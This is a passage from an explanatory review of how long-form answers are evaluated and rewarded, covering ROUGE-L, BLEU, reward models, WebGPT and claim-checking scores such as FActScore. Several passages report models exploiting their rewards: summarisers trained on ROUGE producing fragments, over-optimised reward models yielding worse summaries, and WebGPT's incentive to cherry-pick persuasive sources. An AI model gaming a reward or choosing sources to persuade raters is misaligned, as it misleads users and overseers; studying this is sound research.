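Picking the longer answer matched the experts 68% of the time in the earlier study, but here it matched the annotators on only 43% of English pairs. Any metric that tends to favor long or short answers will look better or worse depending on how the pairs were chosen.

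Skywork-Reward-Llama is a reward model, trained on human comparisons to score answers. It and a related model did little better than ROUGE on these pairs, although both had ranked near the top of a general benchmark for reward models. The large language models did better but were still well below the people. Fan, Ling and colleagues also ran some of these models on the earlier expert pairs. GPT-5 agreed with the experts on 68.9% of them, about the same as picking the longer answer, and Qwen2.5-32B agreed on 74.2%.

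These judges are now old. GPT-4o, o1-mini and the Qwen2.5 models were released in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 58.7% across the two languages, followed in January 2025. The newest, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger models. The best judges of late 2026 would therefore probably score higher. ROUGE is a fixed formula, so its results won't improve with newer models.

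### How a cut-off can make ROUGE look worse

Balamurali and Cheng (2025) found much lower agreement in *Revisiting NLI*, where ROUGE-L matched human judgments on only 28.6% of answers. They built DIVER-QA from 600 questions in five existing datasets, most of them factual and with short references. Five language models answered every question, and three annotators judged whether each of the 3,000 answers matched the reference.

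A yes-or-no judgment needs a yes-or-no metric, so Balamurali and Cheng counted an answer as correct if its score was above 0.5. For ROUGE-L, this is a very demanding rule. Suppose the answer contains the whole reference word for word. Then L = m, and

F = 2m/(m + n),

which is at least 0.5 only when n ≤ 3m. An answer that contains a one-word reference can't be longer than three words, and one that contains a four-word reference can't be longer than twelve. Most of the models wrote full sentences.

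In one example, the question is whether two film directors had the same nationality, and the reference is "yes". A model replied in 19 words that both were American and so had the same nationality. That answer scores 0 because it doesn't contain the word "yes". Adding "Yes" at the start would have raised the score to 2/21, or about 0.10, which is still a failing score.

The paper's figures imply that the annotators accepted about 73% of the answers and that ROUGE-L accepted only about 2% of those. A program that rejected every answer would have scored about 27%, so the 28.6% figure mostly reflects the share of answers that were wrong. Balamurali and Cheng also report a Matthews correlation of 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This measure corrects for the large share of right answers but not for the cut-off, and a lower cut-off would have accepted more of the right answers.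 Pairwise accuracy avoids this problem because it depends only on which score is higher.

The result shows that the same ROUGE-L score, such as 0.3, may belong to a perfect answer or a useless one, depending on how long the texts are. This makes ROUGE-L unsuitable for deciding whether an answer is good enough.

The same study's results for the newer metrics warrant more caution. BERTScore and BLEURT have practically the same accuracy (48.8%) and correlation (0.245). Balamurali and Cheng attribute this to the cut-off, not an error, but the two metrics work differently, and a shared cut-off wouldn't normally make them accept the same answers.

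### Closed questions, where ROUGE does much better

The best evidence for ROUGE-L comes from Xian and colleagues, who had people rate 2,079 answers by seven language models for correctness and informativeness. The answers covered three datasets. WikiEval has factual questions written from 50 Wikipedia pages, usually with one definite answer each. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, and ANTIQUE has open questions that people asked on Yahoo! Answers.

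The table gives the correlation over answers between each metric and the human ratings. The last column is for GPT-4o with detailed grading instructions.

| Dataset | Answers rated | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiEval | 350 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| ASQA | 343 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| ANTIQUE | 1,386 | −0.08 | −0.24 | 0.85 |

On WikiEval, ROUGE-L scores agreed with human judgments slightly better than GPT-4o's did. The correlation was between 0.44 and 0.75 for each of the seven models, so the result wasn't due to one unusual model. The sample was small, at fifty questions, and the annotators saw the reference next to each answer, which may have led them to favor answers that resembled it. But they also saw the reference for ANTIQUE, where the correlation was slightly negative.

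Xian and colleagues attribute the contrast to the type of question. Good answers to a closed question must contain the same facts, so they will share the words for them, while good answers to an open question can contain different facts. ANTIQUE is also the closest of the three to ELI5, since more than half of its questions ask for reasons or instructions, much like the "why" and "how" questions on the forum.

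### What the negative correlation means

The figures in this table come from a row that the paper labels "Average", but they are not averages of the seven models' results. On ANTIQUE, ROUGE-L's correlations for the individual models range from −0.14 to 0.29 and have a mean of about 0.06, but the figure in the "Average" row is −0.08. BERTScore's figure in that row is −0.24, which cannot be an average, even a weighted one, because the lowest figure for any model is −0.10.

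Xian and colleagues don't define the row, but they say they computed correlations across the entire dataset. They most likely pooled the answers of all seven models and computed a single correlation. A pooled correlation can fall outside the range of the correlations for individual models because it also depends on differences between the models.

Suppose one model's two answers get human ratings of 4 and 5 and ROUGE-L scores of 0.10 and 0.12, while a weaker model's two answers get ratings of 1 and 2 and scores of 0.20 and 0.22. Within each model, the better answer has the higher score, so the rank correlation is 1 for each. Across all four answers, the rank correlation is −0.6, because the weaker model has the higher scores.

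On ANTIQUE, ROUGE-L was almost unrelated to the ratings within a single model. Across all the models together, the relation was negative, so the models with better answers seem to have had lower scores. Length may be the reason, since Xian and colleagues also found that ROUGE-L and BERTScore fell as answers got longer. If so, averaging each model's scores would not help, because ROUGE-L would tend to rank the models in the wrong order.

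Differences between models also raised GPT-4o's figure on ANTIQUE. That figure, 0.85, is higher than its result for any single model, and those results average about 0.71. GPT-4o was still good at judging answers that all came from one model.

### One metric measured over systems and over answers

In *CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025), ROUGE-L agrees well with human judgments when comparing systems, but much less well when comparing individual answers. The dataset contains questions about local knowledge in Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, some of them about a picture. The reference answers are short, averaging about 20 to 35 characters, and most are names or other noun phrases. Two annotators judged whether each system's answer was correct.

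The table shows the correlation between the annotators' judgments and the scores from ROUGE-L, chrF (which counts shared sequences of characters), BLEURT, and the language model LLaMA 3.3 as a judge.

| Metric | Text questions, over systems | Text questions, over answers | Picture questions, over systems | Picture questions, over answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
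| chrF | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| BLEURT | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| LLaMA 3.3 as judge | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

Libovický and colleagues write that ROUGE-L, chrF and BLEU, an older overlap score from machine translation, all have correlations with human judgments above 0.85 when comparing systems on text questions. In the rank correlations in their table, only chrF exceeds 0.85 for correctness. ROUGE-L reaches 0.88 when an answer must also be true, relevant and coherent. They attribute these results to the many names in the answers, because a system that knows the right name will usually write it the same way as the reference.

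The correlations across systems are less impressive than they look because each compares only about five models. With five models, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9. The models also differed a lot in quality. On the Czech text questions, the judge accepted 57.5% of the best model's answers and 22.6% of the weakest one's, a gap almost any sensible metric could detect. Even so, ROUGE-L's correlation of 0.83 is an average over six combinations of country and language, so it doesn't depend on a single ranking.

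Across answers, ROUGE-L scores have a correlation of 0.48 with human judgments, far higher than any of their correlations on open questions. This is still well below the language model's 0.79, even though these answers are short and full of names.

### When overlap is informative

Word overlap is most useful when the words that make an answer right are a large part of the reference. In CUS-QA, the reference is often just a name, so an answer with a different name shares few or no words with it. In a 65-word paragraph about who ruled France in 1830, a wrong name changes only one or two words.

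On ASQA, ROUGE-L's correlation with human ratings was only 0.11, compared with 0.41 for checking whether an answer contained the short facts from the reference. ROUGE-L did this badly even though human answers to the same question share far more words on ASQA than on ELI5. Some of those shared words don't affect whether an answer is right, which would explain the low correlation.

WikiEval shows that overlap scores can agree with human judgments on longer answers if the question is closed enough, but it is the only one of these datasets where they do. Anyone using ROUGE-L on a new dataset would first need people to rate a sample of the answers. Good results on another factual dataset are not enough, since ASQA and WikiEval are both factual and gave very different results.

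The systems' answers should also be similar in length and style, so that neither decides the ranking. Comparing two training runs of the same model comes closer to this than comparing a fine-tuned model that writes like a Reddit user with a general chatbot. "ELI5: Long Form Question Answering" (2019) claimed no more than this for ROUGE.

If these conditions hold, a large test set helps by averaging out the errors on single answers. ROUGE-L is still unsuitable for choosing the better of two paragraphs, as a system must when it generates several answers and returns only one.

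## From overlap scores to human preference as the training reward

A score can also guide training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This score is called a reward.

A weak metric does more harm as a training reward than as a reported result. When researchers only report ROUGE-L, most of the systems they compare were not built to exploit it, so they rarely produce the useless answers it overrates. Krishna and colleagues had to construct such an answer by copying the question five times. A model trained to maximize ROUGE-L produces many kinds of answer and shifts towards whichever score best, including those the metric overrates.

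Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow a bell curve. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 3, the score has a standard deviation of √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.2. The highest of 64 scores is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, or 7.4 points. Quality accounts for only a tenth of the score's variance, so it accounts for a tenth of that gain. The highest-scoring answer is therefore about 0.7 points better in quality than the average answer, while picking by quality would have gained 2.3 points.

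Selection still helps a little in this example, but it can hurt if the highest-scoring answers are bad in ways that ordinary answers are not. For instance, a model rewarded with ROUGE-L could learn to pad its answers, because even irrelevant words can raise the score.

### Training summarisers for ROUGE

The early evidence comes from summarisation. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used about 287,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles with reference summaries that averaged 53 words. They first trained a model to predict each next word of the reference, then continued training with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the model wrote one summary by sampling words from its predicted probabilities and another by always taking the most likely word. Training made the sampled summary more likely if its ROUGE-L score was the higher of the two,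 and less likely if it was the lower.

Another version combined this reward with ordinary next-word prediction. Five crowdworkers then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.3 | 35.5 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| ROUGE-L as reward | 41.2 | 39.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Both combined | 39.9 | 36.9 | 7.0 | 7.5 |

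The model trained only on the reward had the highest ROUGE scores and the worst ratings. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button scored 50 on ROUGE-1, compared with 42 for the next-word model's summary, but it trailed off into fragments such as "In. . . And." It also appears to describe Button finishing ahead of a rival in a race that Button never started. The next-word model made things up too, including a visit to Azerbaijan. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often ended abruptly.

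The combined version got the best ratings, so ROUGE-L can help as part of a reward if something else keeps the text fluent. The paper's abstract obscures this by reporting the ROUGE-1 score of 41.2 alongside a claim of better human ratings, although the two results come from different models. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) excluded a model trained purely by reinforcement learning, apparently the one that scored 41.2, from its comparison because the model's output was hard to read.

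*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE with a reward learned from people's choices. The OpenAI team collected about 65,000 human comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts and trained reward models to predict which summary people would prefer. One language model then wrote up to 2,048 summaries of each post, and the team kept the one with the highest ROUGE score or the highest reward.

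As the number of summaries to choose from grew, quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models, even though ROUGE was computed against the human summary for each candidate and the reward models scored it from the post alone.

ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It matched people's preferences on about 57% of pairs from models trained only to imitate human summaries, but on just 50% of pairs from the model trained on human preferences. The pairs from that model were harder to judge, since people agreed with each other on only about 60% of them, but the larger reward model still matched people's preferences on 62%.

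Learned rewards eventually fail in the same way. As Stiennon and colleagues optimized summarization models more strongly against an early reward model, people's ratings of the summaries first rose and then fell, until higher rewards were associated with worse summaries.

### How a reward model learns from choices

To train a reward model, researchers show people two answers to the same question and record which one they prefer. The reward model is a language model that outputs a single number for each answer. If answers a₁ and a₂ have scores s₁ and s₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers a₁ is

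P(a₁ preferred) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)).

The model's predicted probability that a person will prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the model to minimise −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the choice the person made.

Suppose a partly trained reward model gives the sound answer about white boats a score of 0.2 and the false one 1.2. It then predicts that a person will prefer the sound answer with probability 1/(1 + e) = 0.27. If the person does prefer it, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31.

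The loss falls at a rate of 1 − P = 0.73 per unit as the sound answer's score rises, and at the same rate as the false answer's score falls. With a step size of 0.5, the sound answer's score rises by 0.37 to 0.57, and the false answer's score falls by the same amount to 0.83. The predicted probability rises from 0.27 to 0.43. If the model had already given the sound answer a probability of 0.73, the same step size would have moved each score by only 0.13.

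A reward model computes its scores from a network's weights, so each training step also changes the scores of similar answers. The model can therefore score answers that nobody has compared. It also needs no reference answer, so a sound answer can earn a high score even if it shares no words with what a Redditor wrote.

The formula treats disagreement between people as random noise in their ratings on a single scale. If four out of five experts prefer one answer, the best-fitting difference between the two answers' scores is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, regardless of why the fifth expert disagreed.

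### Using the score to select and to train

The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n or rejection sampling. This requires no further training of the model that writes the answers, but it takes n times as much computation for each question. ROUGE can't be used this way for a new question, because there is no reference answer to compare the answers with.

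Reinforcement learning instead changes the model so that a single attempt tends to score well. To stop it from drifting too far, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score s:

R = s − β log(π/π₀).

Here π is the probability the model now gives its answer, π₀ is the probability the original model gives the same answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.05, an answer that has become 20 times as likely loses 0.05 × ln 20 ≈ 0.15 points.

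The KL divergence, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over the model's answers, measures how far the model has moved from the original. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.2 when n is 64. The final models that Stiennon and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning had KL divergences of 14 and 18. At the same average reward, both methods produced summaries of similar quality, but reinforcement learning had moved the model further from the original. Best-of-n is safer in one respect, because it can only choose among answers that the original model would write.

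### How WebGPT searched and cited

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) brought this approach to ELI5. It made human comparisons the main metric, citing the finding by Krishna and colleagues that ROUGE-L is not meaningful. The team started from three sizes of GPT-3, the largest with 175 billion parameters, and gave the model a text-only web browser.

At each step, the model received the question, the visible part of the current page and a summary of its past actions. It replied with a command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The browser saved each quoted passage with the page's title and domain. When the model stopped browsing or reached a limit, it received the question and the saved passages and wrote its answer, citing the passages by number.

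The browser removed links to Reddit and Quora so that the model couldn't copy answers from them. It also blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or the reference answer. Like other filters based on shared words, this one would have let paraphrases through.

The main purpose of the references was to help people judge the answers. Checking whether a passage supports a claim is much easier than checking whether the claim is true, and two raters are more likely to agree on the result.

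### What the raters did

Fifty-six contractors, most with at least an undergraduate degree, answered about 6,200 questions using the browser and made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of model-written answers. More than 90% of the questions for each task came from ELI5. Answering a question took around 15 minutes, and comparing two answers took around 10.

For a full comparison, a rater judged how trustworthy each answer's sources were, marked which claims had support, and compared the answers on several criteria before giving an overall verdict. A claim counted as supported if it was common knowledge or a reliable reference backed it up. Raters did not have to do their own research. They were to give the most weight to unsupported information, then to whether the answer addressed the core question, then to additional helpful information, coherence and citation errors, and finally to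 irrelevant material.

Most of these steps were optional 90% of the time, and Nakano and colleagues used only the overall verdict for training. They also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other judgments, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy.

### Training stages and results

The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations, training it to imitate the contractors' commands. They then trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons, counting a tie as a 50% preference for each answer. They used the reward model for best-of-n selection and, separately, for reinforcement learning.

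The table gives the results for the largest model, with ties counted as half a win.

| Answers compared | Preference for the first |
|---|---|
| Best of 64 and human demonstrators | 56% |
| Best of 64 and the top-voted Reddit answer | 69% |
| Best of 64 and imitation alone | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning and imitation alone | 58% |

On the same measure, the 2021 system by Krishna and colleagues reached only 23% against Reddit answers. That system was much smaller than WebGPT and different people judged it, so the change in reward explains only part of the improvement.

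Nakano and colleagues consider the comparison with their demonstrators more meaningful than the one with Reddit. For the Reddit comparison, they removed the citations and hired new raters with minimal instructions, but the answers still differed in style. Many Reddit answers also showed little effort. One randomly chosen test question asks why people decided that certain words were "bad", and the reference answer just recommends a podcast about swearing. WebGPT's answer explains which subjects such words tend to come from. ROUGE-L would have scored this explanation by its word overlap with the podcast recommendation.

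The 56% result suggests that the model learned something beyond imitation from the comparisons, since a perfect imitator of the demonstrators would win half the time. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that a model could exceed 50% just by being more consistent than the people it copies. The model also had 64 attempts at each question, while a demonstrator submitted one answer.

### Why best-of-n beat reinforcement learning

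Under the preference formula, a 68% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.75 points and a 58% win rate to a lead of 0.32. Reinforcement learning therefore gained less than half as much as best-of-64, and combining the two was hardly better than best-of-64 alone.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more websites and judge afterwards which visits were useful. Reinforcement learning also makes answers less varied, which leaves less to choose from when the methods are combined. The reward model was trained mostly on answers produced by imitation and best-of-n, so it may have been easier for reinforcement learning to exploit. The experiments don't show how much each reason contributed.

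To check for such exploitation, the researchers trained a second reward model on different comparisons and used it to score the answers that the first had selected. Its scores predicted human preferences well when the first model chose from up to 64 attempts. The researchers expected the second model to become too optimistic with many more attempts, because selection would eventually favor answers that both models overrated.

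### Verified quotes and separate rewards

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) presents GopherCite, a system that writes its evidence in a fixed format so that a program can confirm that each quote appears word for word in the source. People then judge whether the quote supports the answer, and their ratings are used to train a reward model. As in WebGPT, the reward model is used both to select answers and to train the system.

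GopherCite can also decline to answer if the reward model's score suggests low confidence. But an exact quote doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since the source may be wrong or the quote may omit important context.

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) uses separate rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness instead of one overall score for a long answer. People mark where each error is and what kind it is. If three sentences of an answer are right and one is false, a low overall score doesn't show which sentence to change. People also find it hard to compare two long answers with different faults.

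This is close to what Xu and colleagues later recommended for evaluation, after their experts disagreed about how to weigh such qualities. Separate rewards make those weights explicit, but if a developer adds the rewards together, someone still has to decide how much completeness makes up for a factual error.

### What preference rewards inherit

A reward model can only learn what its raters notice. WebGPT's raters checked whether sources supported the claims in an answer, so a false claim with a convincing source could pass. Nakano and colleagues warn that this gives a model an incentive to cherry-pick sources that raters find persuasive. They didn't directly test whether WebGPT invented fewer facts than GPT-3, because their raters had trouble spotting subtle fabrications. They also note that citations make answers look more authoritative, so readers may trust the remaining errors more.

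WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in a question. In a test with 60 questions about conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, it tended to give inaccurate answers more often to questions that assumed the false belief than to neutral or sceptical ones, though the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. Raters who reward support for an answer won't necessarily penalise one that fails to challenge the question.

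Preference for length is better documented. Stiennon and colleagues' models, trained with human feedback, wrote summaries that were longer than the references. Adjusting for length reduced how often people preferred these summaries to the references by about five percentage points, to around 65% for the larger model. The reward model was also more biased toward length than the people whose judgments it was trained on. When an editor improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% or 66% of the time (the paper gives both figures). When the edit made the summary longer, the two rates were nearly identical, at 89%.

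Reward models can also score repetitive text too highly. The larger model scored a post's title written twice above the same title written once in 42% of cases, and the smaller model did so in 15%. Copying the question similarly earned a high ROUGE-L score. In the expert pairs collected by Xu and colleagues, length alone predicted the experts' preferences about as well as two reward models did.

### When BLEU worked as a reward

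Surprisingly, given these results, an overlap score has since worked as a reward. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models with BLEU, the older score from machine translation. Mohit Iyyer, who co-wrote the 2021 critique of ROUGE-L, also co-wrote this paper.

BLEU is based on precision. Let p₁ to p₄ be the shares of the answer's single words, word pairs, three-word sequences and four-word sequences that also occur in a reference. With equal weights,

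BLEU = B × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^(1/4).

B penalises short answers. It is 1 if the answer is longer than the reference, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the answer's length and r the reference's. An eight-word answer to a ten-word reference gets B = exp(−0.25) = 0.78. When there are several references, different parts of an answer can match different references, whereas KILT compares the whole answer with each reference in turn.

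Chang and colleagues first checked how often BLEU scores matched human preferences on 889 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots. Other language models wrote the reference answers used to compute BLEU.

| Scorer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
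| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

(The introduction gives 75.6% for the last model.) A single reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o was enough to reach over 72%, and ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well as BLEU. References from weak or wordy models worked poorly. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, while Claude's were only 1.6 times as long.

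This is far above the 52% that ROUGE-L reached on the pairs collected by Xu and colleagues, but the Chatbot Arena pairs were probably easier. On the harder pairs in LFQA-E, ROUGE-1 was also only about two points behind a reward model from the same family as these two, but neither ROUGE-1 nor that model was reliable. Matching a reward model on Chatbot Arena therefore doesn't show that BLEU can judge difficult long answers.

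### Training with BLEU

For training, Chang and colleagues used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares answers to the same prompt. As *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) sets out, it converts each answer's reward r into an advantage,

A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group of answers. Three answers with BLEU scores of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.20 get advantages of −0.9, −0.5 and 1.4. Training makes the last one more likely, even though 0.20 is a low score. This avoids one weakness of overlap scores, which is that the same value can mean different things for different questions.

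Chang and colleagues trained three models on 5,000 prompts, selected from a pool of 50,000 because the starting model had its lowest BLEU scores on them. Most prompts in the pool were writing tasks, and people had written 45% of the pool's references. The table shows each model's average score on four instruction-following tests graded by GPT-4.1 mini.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
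|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

BLEU worked as a reward, since random rewards gave little or no benefit. It came close to the reward model on two of the three models and fell 2.4 points behind on the smallest. On Llama, imitating the references did best.

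In a small human check, two of the paper's co-authors, who hadn't seen any outputs before, compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7-billion-parameter models. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%. These figures count every tie in favour of BLEU, so the second annotator strictly preferred the other model's answer 47.5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that BLEU training didn't ruin the answers, but weaker evidence that the two models' answers were equally good.

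On VeriScore, an automatic measure of factual claims, the BLEU-trained model scored higher than the others on two sets of questions and about the same as the reward-model version on a third. Chang and colleagues note that VeriScore doesn't necessarily measure whether an answer addresses the question.

### How these conditions differ from ELI5

The main difference is the reference answer. A strong language model usually writes a complete, well-organised answer, so another answer that shares its words often shares its content and format. In one example, a user asks for the world population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English, and BLEU gives a higher score to the answer with the right figure and headings for both languages. By contrast, the top-voted answer on ELI5 may be a personal theory or a podcast recommendation, and the experts in the study by Xu and colleagues often preferred a model's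 answer to a popular Reddit one.

Training was also fairly light. Each update used four prompts, so one pass through 5,000 prompts took about 1,250 updates, and answers were capped at 512 tokens. In the ROUGE experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, quality also rose at first and declined only with stronger selection. Chang and colleagues did not fully explore longer training, so it is unclear whether BLEU would still work as a reward if training continued.

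The starting models were much better too. Paulus and colleagues trained a small network that had learned to write from news summaries alone, while Qwen2.5 was already fluent and could follow many instructions. Chang and colleagues credit stronger base models, better references and better training algorithms for their success, but they didn't isolate the contribution of each.

BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where correct answers can look very different, and open explanations have some of the same variety. References written by a stronger model also become harder to obtain as the model in training improves. The developer of the strongest model has no better model to supply references, but people can still compare two answers they couldn't have written themselves.

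Other recent work on long answers has moved away from word overlap. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* proposes PrefBERT, a learned scorer, as the reward for GRPO. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) address the problem that open-ended tasks often have no reliable reference answers. They have a language model compare answers to the same question in repeated tournaments, guided by a list of criteria, and turn the results into rewards. On Deep Research Bench, this method scored 4.52 points higher than the best of the other reward designs they tested.

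## Evaluators that check claims and citations

ROUGE-L, BLEU and BERTScore all compare one text with another. Since 2022, researchers have also built scores that check whether an answer contains particular facts, whether its claims are true, and whether its cited sources support them. Such scores should be able to tell the sound answer about white boats from the false one, which ROUGE-L ranked higher. But they depend on programs that find and judge each claim in a text, and those programs make mistakes too.

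### Short answers inside a long one

The ASQA dataset of ambiguous factual questions was an early step in this direction. Each question comes with two to six more specific versions, each with its own short answer. The question about who ruled France in 1830, for example, has two versions. Stelmakh and colleagues reasoned that a good long answer should let a reader answer every version, and they based two scores on this idea.

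The simpler metric, exact match, is the share of the short answers that appear word for word in the long answer. An answer that names only one of the two French rulers gets 0.5. The other metric, Disambig-F1, uses a separate reading model to extract a short answer from the long one for each specific version of the question, then measures how many words the extracted answer shares with the correct one.

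One of the dataset's questions asks who won the mayoral race in St. Petersburg, Florida. The correct short answers are Rick Kriseman for 2017 and 2013, and Bill Foster for 2009. A system wrote that Kriseman won in 2016, when there was no election, and that Rick Baker won in 2017, then contradicted itself by saying Kriseman beat Baker in 2017. Exact match gives this answer two out of three because it contains the name "Kriseman", which is correct for two of the years. Disambig-F1 is stricter because the reading model may extract "Rick Baker" for 2017, but that wrong answer would still get 0.5 because Baker and Kriseman share a first name.

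The table shows both scores next to ROUGE-L. T5 is a language model, and DPR is the retriever that also appeared on the KILT leaderboard.

| Answer | ROUGE-L | Exact match | Disambig-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question copied eight times | 15.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| T5 without documents | 33.5 | 10.3 | 7.4 |
| Top passage found by DPR | 33.8 | 30.1 | 16.7 |
| T5 with five retrieved passages | 43.0 | 41.0 | 26.4 |
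| Human who had seen the short answers | 49.4 | 98.4 | 77.4 |

Copying the question scored well on ELI5 but scores close to zero on the new metrics. ROUGE-L also gives nearly the same score to the answers T5 writes from memory and the passages DPR retrieves, although the passages contain about three times as many of the short answers.

Both new scores measure only recall, so adding a false statement doesn't directly lower either one. To discourage padding, Stelmakh and colleagues take the geometric mean of Disambig-F1 and ROUGE-L. They compared this combined score with their own blind judgments of six sets of answers to 45 questions. Its correlation with overall preference was 0.95, versus 0.93 for Disambig-F1 alone and 0.82 for ROUGE-L alone. But people had written two of the six sets, and these were much better than the rest, so a high correlation was easy to get.

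Xian and colleagues found that Disambig-F1 correlated with human ratings at only 0.23 across individual answers, compared with 0.41 for exact match. The reading model is probably part of the problem, because Stelmakh and colleagues could answer 94% of the specific questions from the best human answers, but those answers scored only 77.4 on Disambig-F1.

The main limitation is that someone has to write the specific questions and short answers first. Stelmakh and colleagues could take theirs from an existing dataset. No such set exists for "How do Jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems?", and it's hard to see what short answers it would contain.

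### Checking an answer claim by claim

Claim checking needs no reference answer. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed an influential version of it, and two of the three people who wrote the 2021 critique of ROUGE-L, Kalpesh Krishna and Mohit Iyyer, worked on it. It has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. "White paint absorbs sunlight and keeps the boat warm" becomes "white paint absorbs sunlight" and "white paint keeps the boat warm".
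2. A retriever looks for passages about each fact in a trusted source, such as Wikipedia.
3. A language model reads the passages and labels the fact as supported or not supported.
4. The program divides the number of supported facts by the total number of facts.

The result is a precision score. The false answer about boats should get 0, and the correct one should get 1 if the source covers the subject.

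Splitting the answer into individual facts matters because a sentence can be partly right. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

Min and colleagues first had human annotators check biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based system Perplexity 71.5%. Each biography cost about $4 to check, so they automated the process. For each system, at least one automatic version came within two points of the human score, but no single version did so for all three.

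Some of that accuracy came from errors that cancelled out. ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately than a smaller model did, but most of its mistakes were accepting facts that Wikipedia didn't support. The smaller model's mistakes were more evenly split between accepting unsupported facts and rejecting supported ones, so its average scores were often closer to the truth. As with ROUGE, an accurate average score for a system doesn't mean that the individual judgments behind it are reliable.

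Biographies are also an easy case. The method assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions, and say that the score isn't suitable for open-ended or debatable material. Many of the "why" questions on ELI5 are open-ended or debatable.

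### Adding recall

A model can get a high precision score by saying very little. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Their score also leaves out questions the model declines to answer, so a model raises its score by declining the hard ones.

SAFE, a claim checker that uses Google Search, came out in 2024 together with LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. Its score, F1@K, adds a form of recall. Nobody can list every relevant fact, so the user picks a number K of supported claims that counts as complete. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, give the formula. For an answer with n claims, of which S are supported:

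- precision: P = S/n
- recall: R = min(S/K, 1)
- F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S = 0

Suppose two systems answer the jellyfish question. One gives a short, safe answer with 5 claims, all of them supported. The other gives a fuller answer with 20 claims, 16 of them supported. With K = 20, the scores are:

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Fuller | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

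The short answer has higher precision but a clearly lower combined score. The combined ranking depends on K, though, and with K = 6 the short answer scores 0.91 and the fuller one 0.89.

The choice of K has a large effect on scores. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 on LongFact with K = 64 and 66.4 with K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 with K = 64, which suggests that its answers contained about 40 supported claims.

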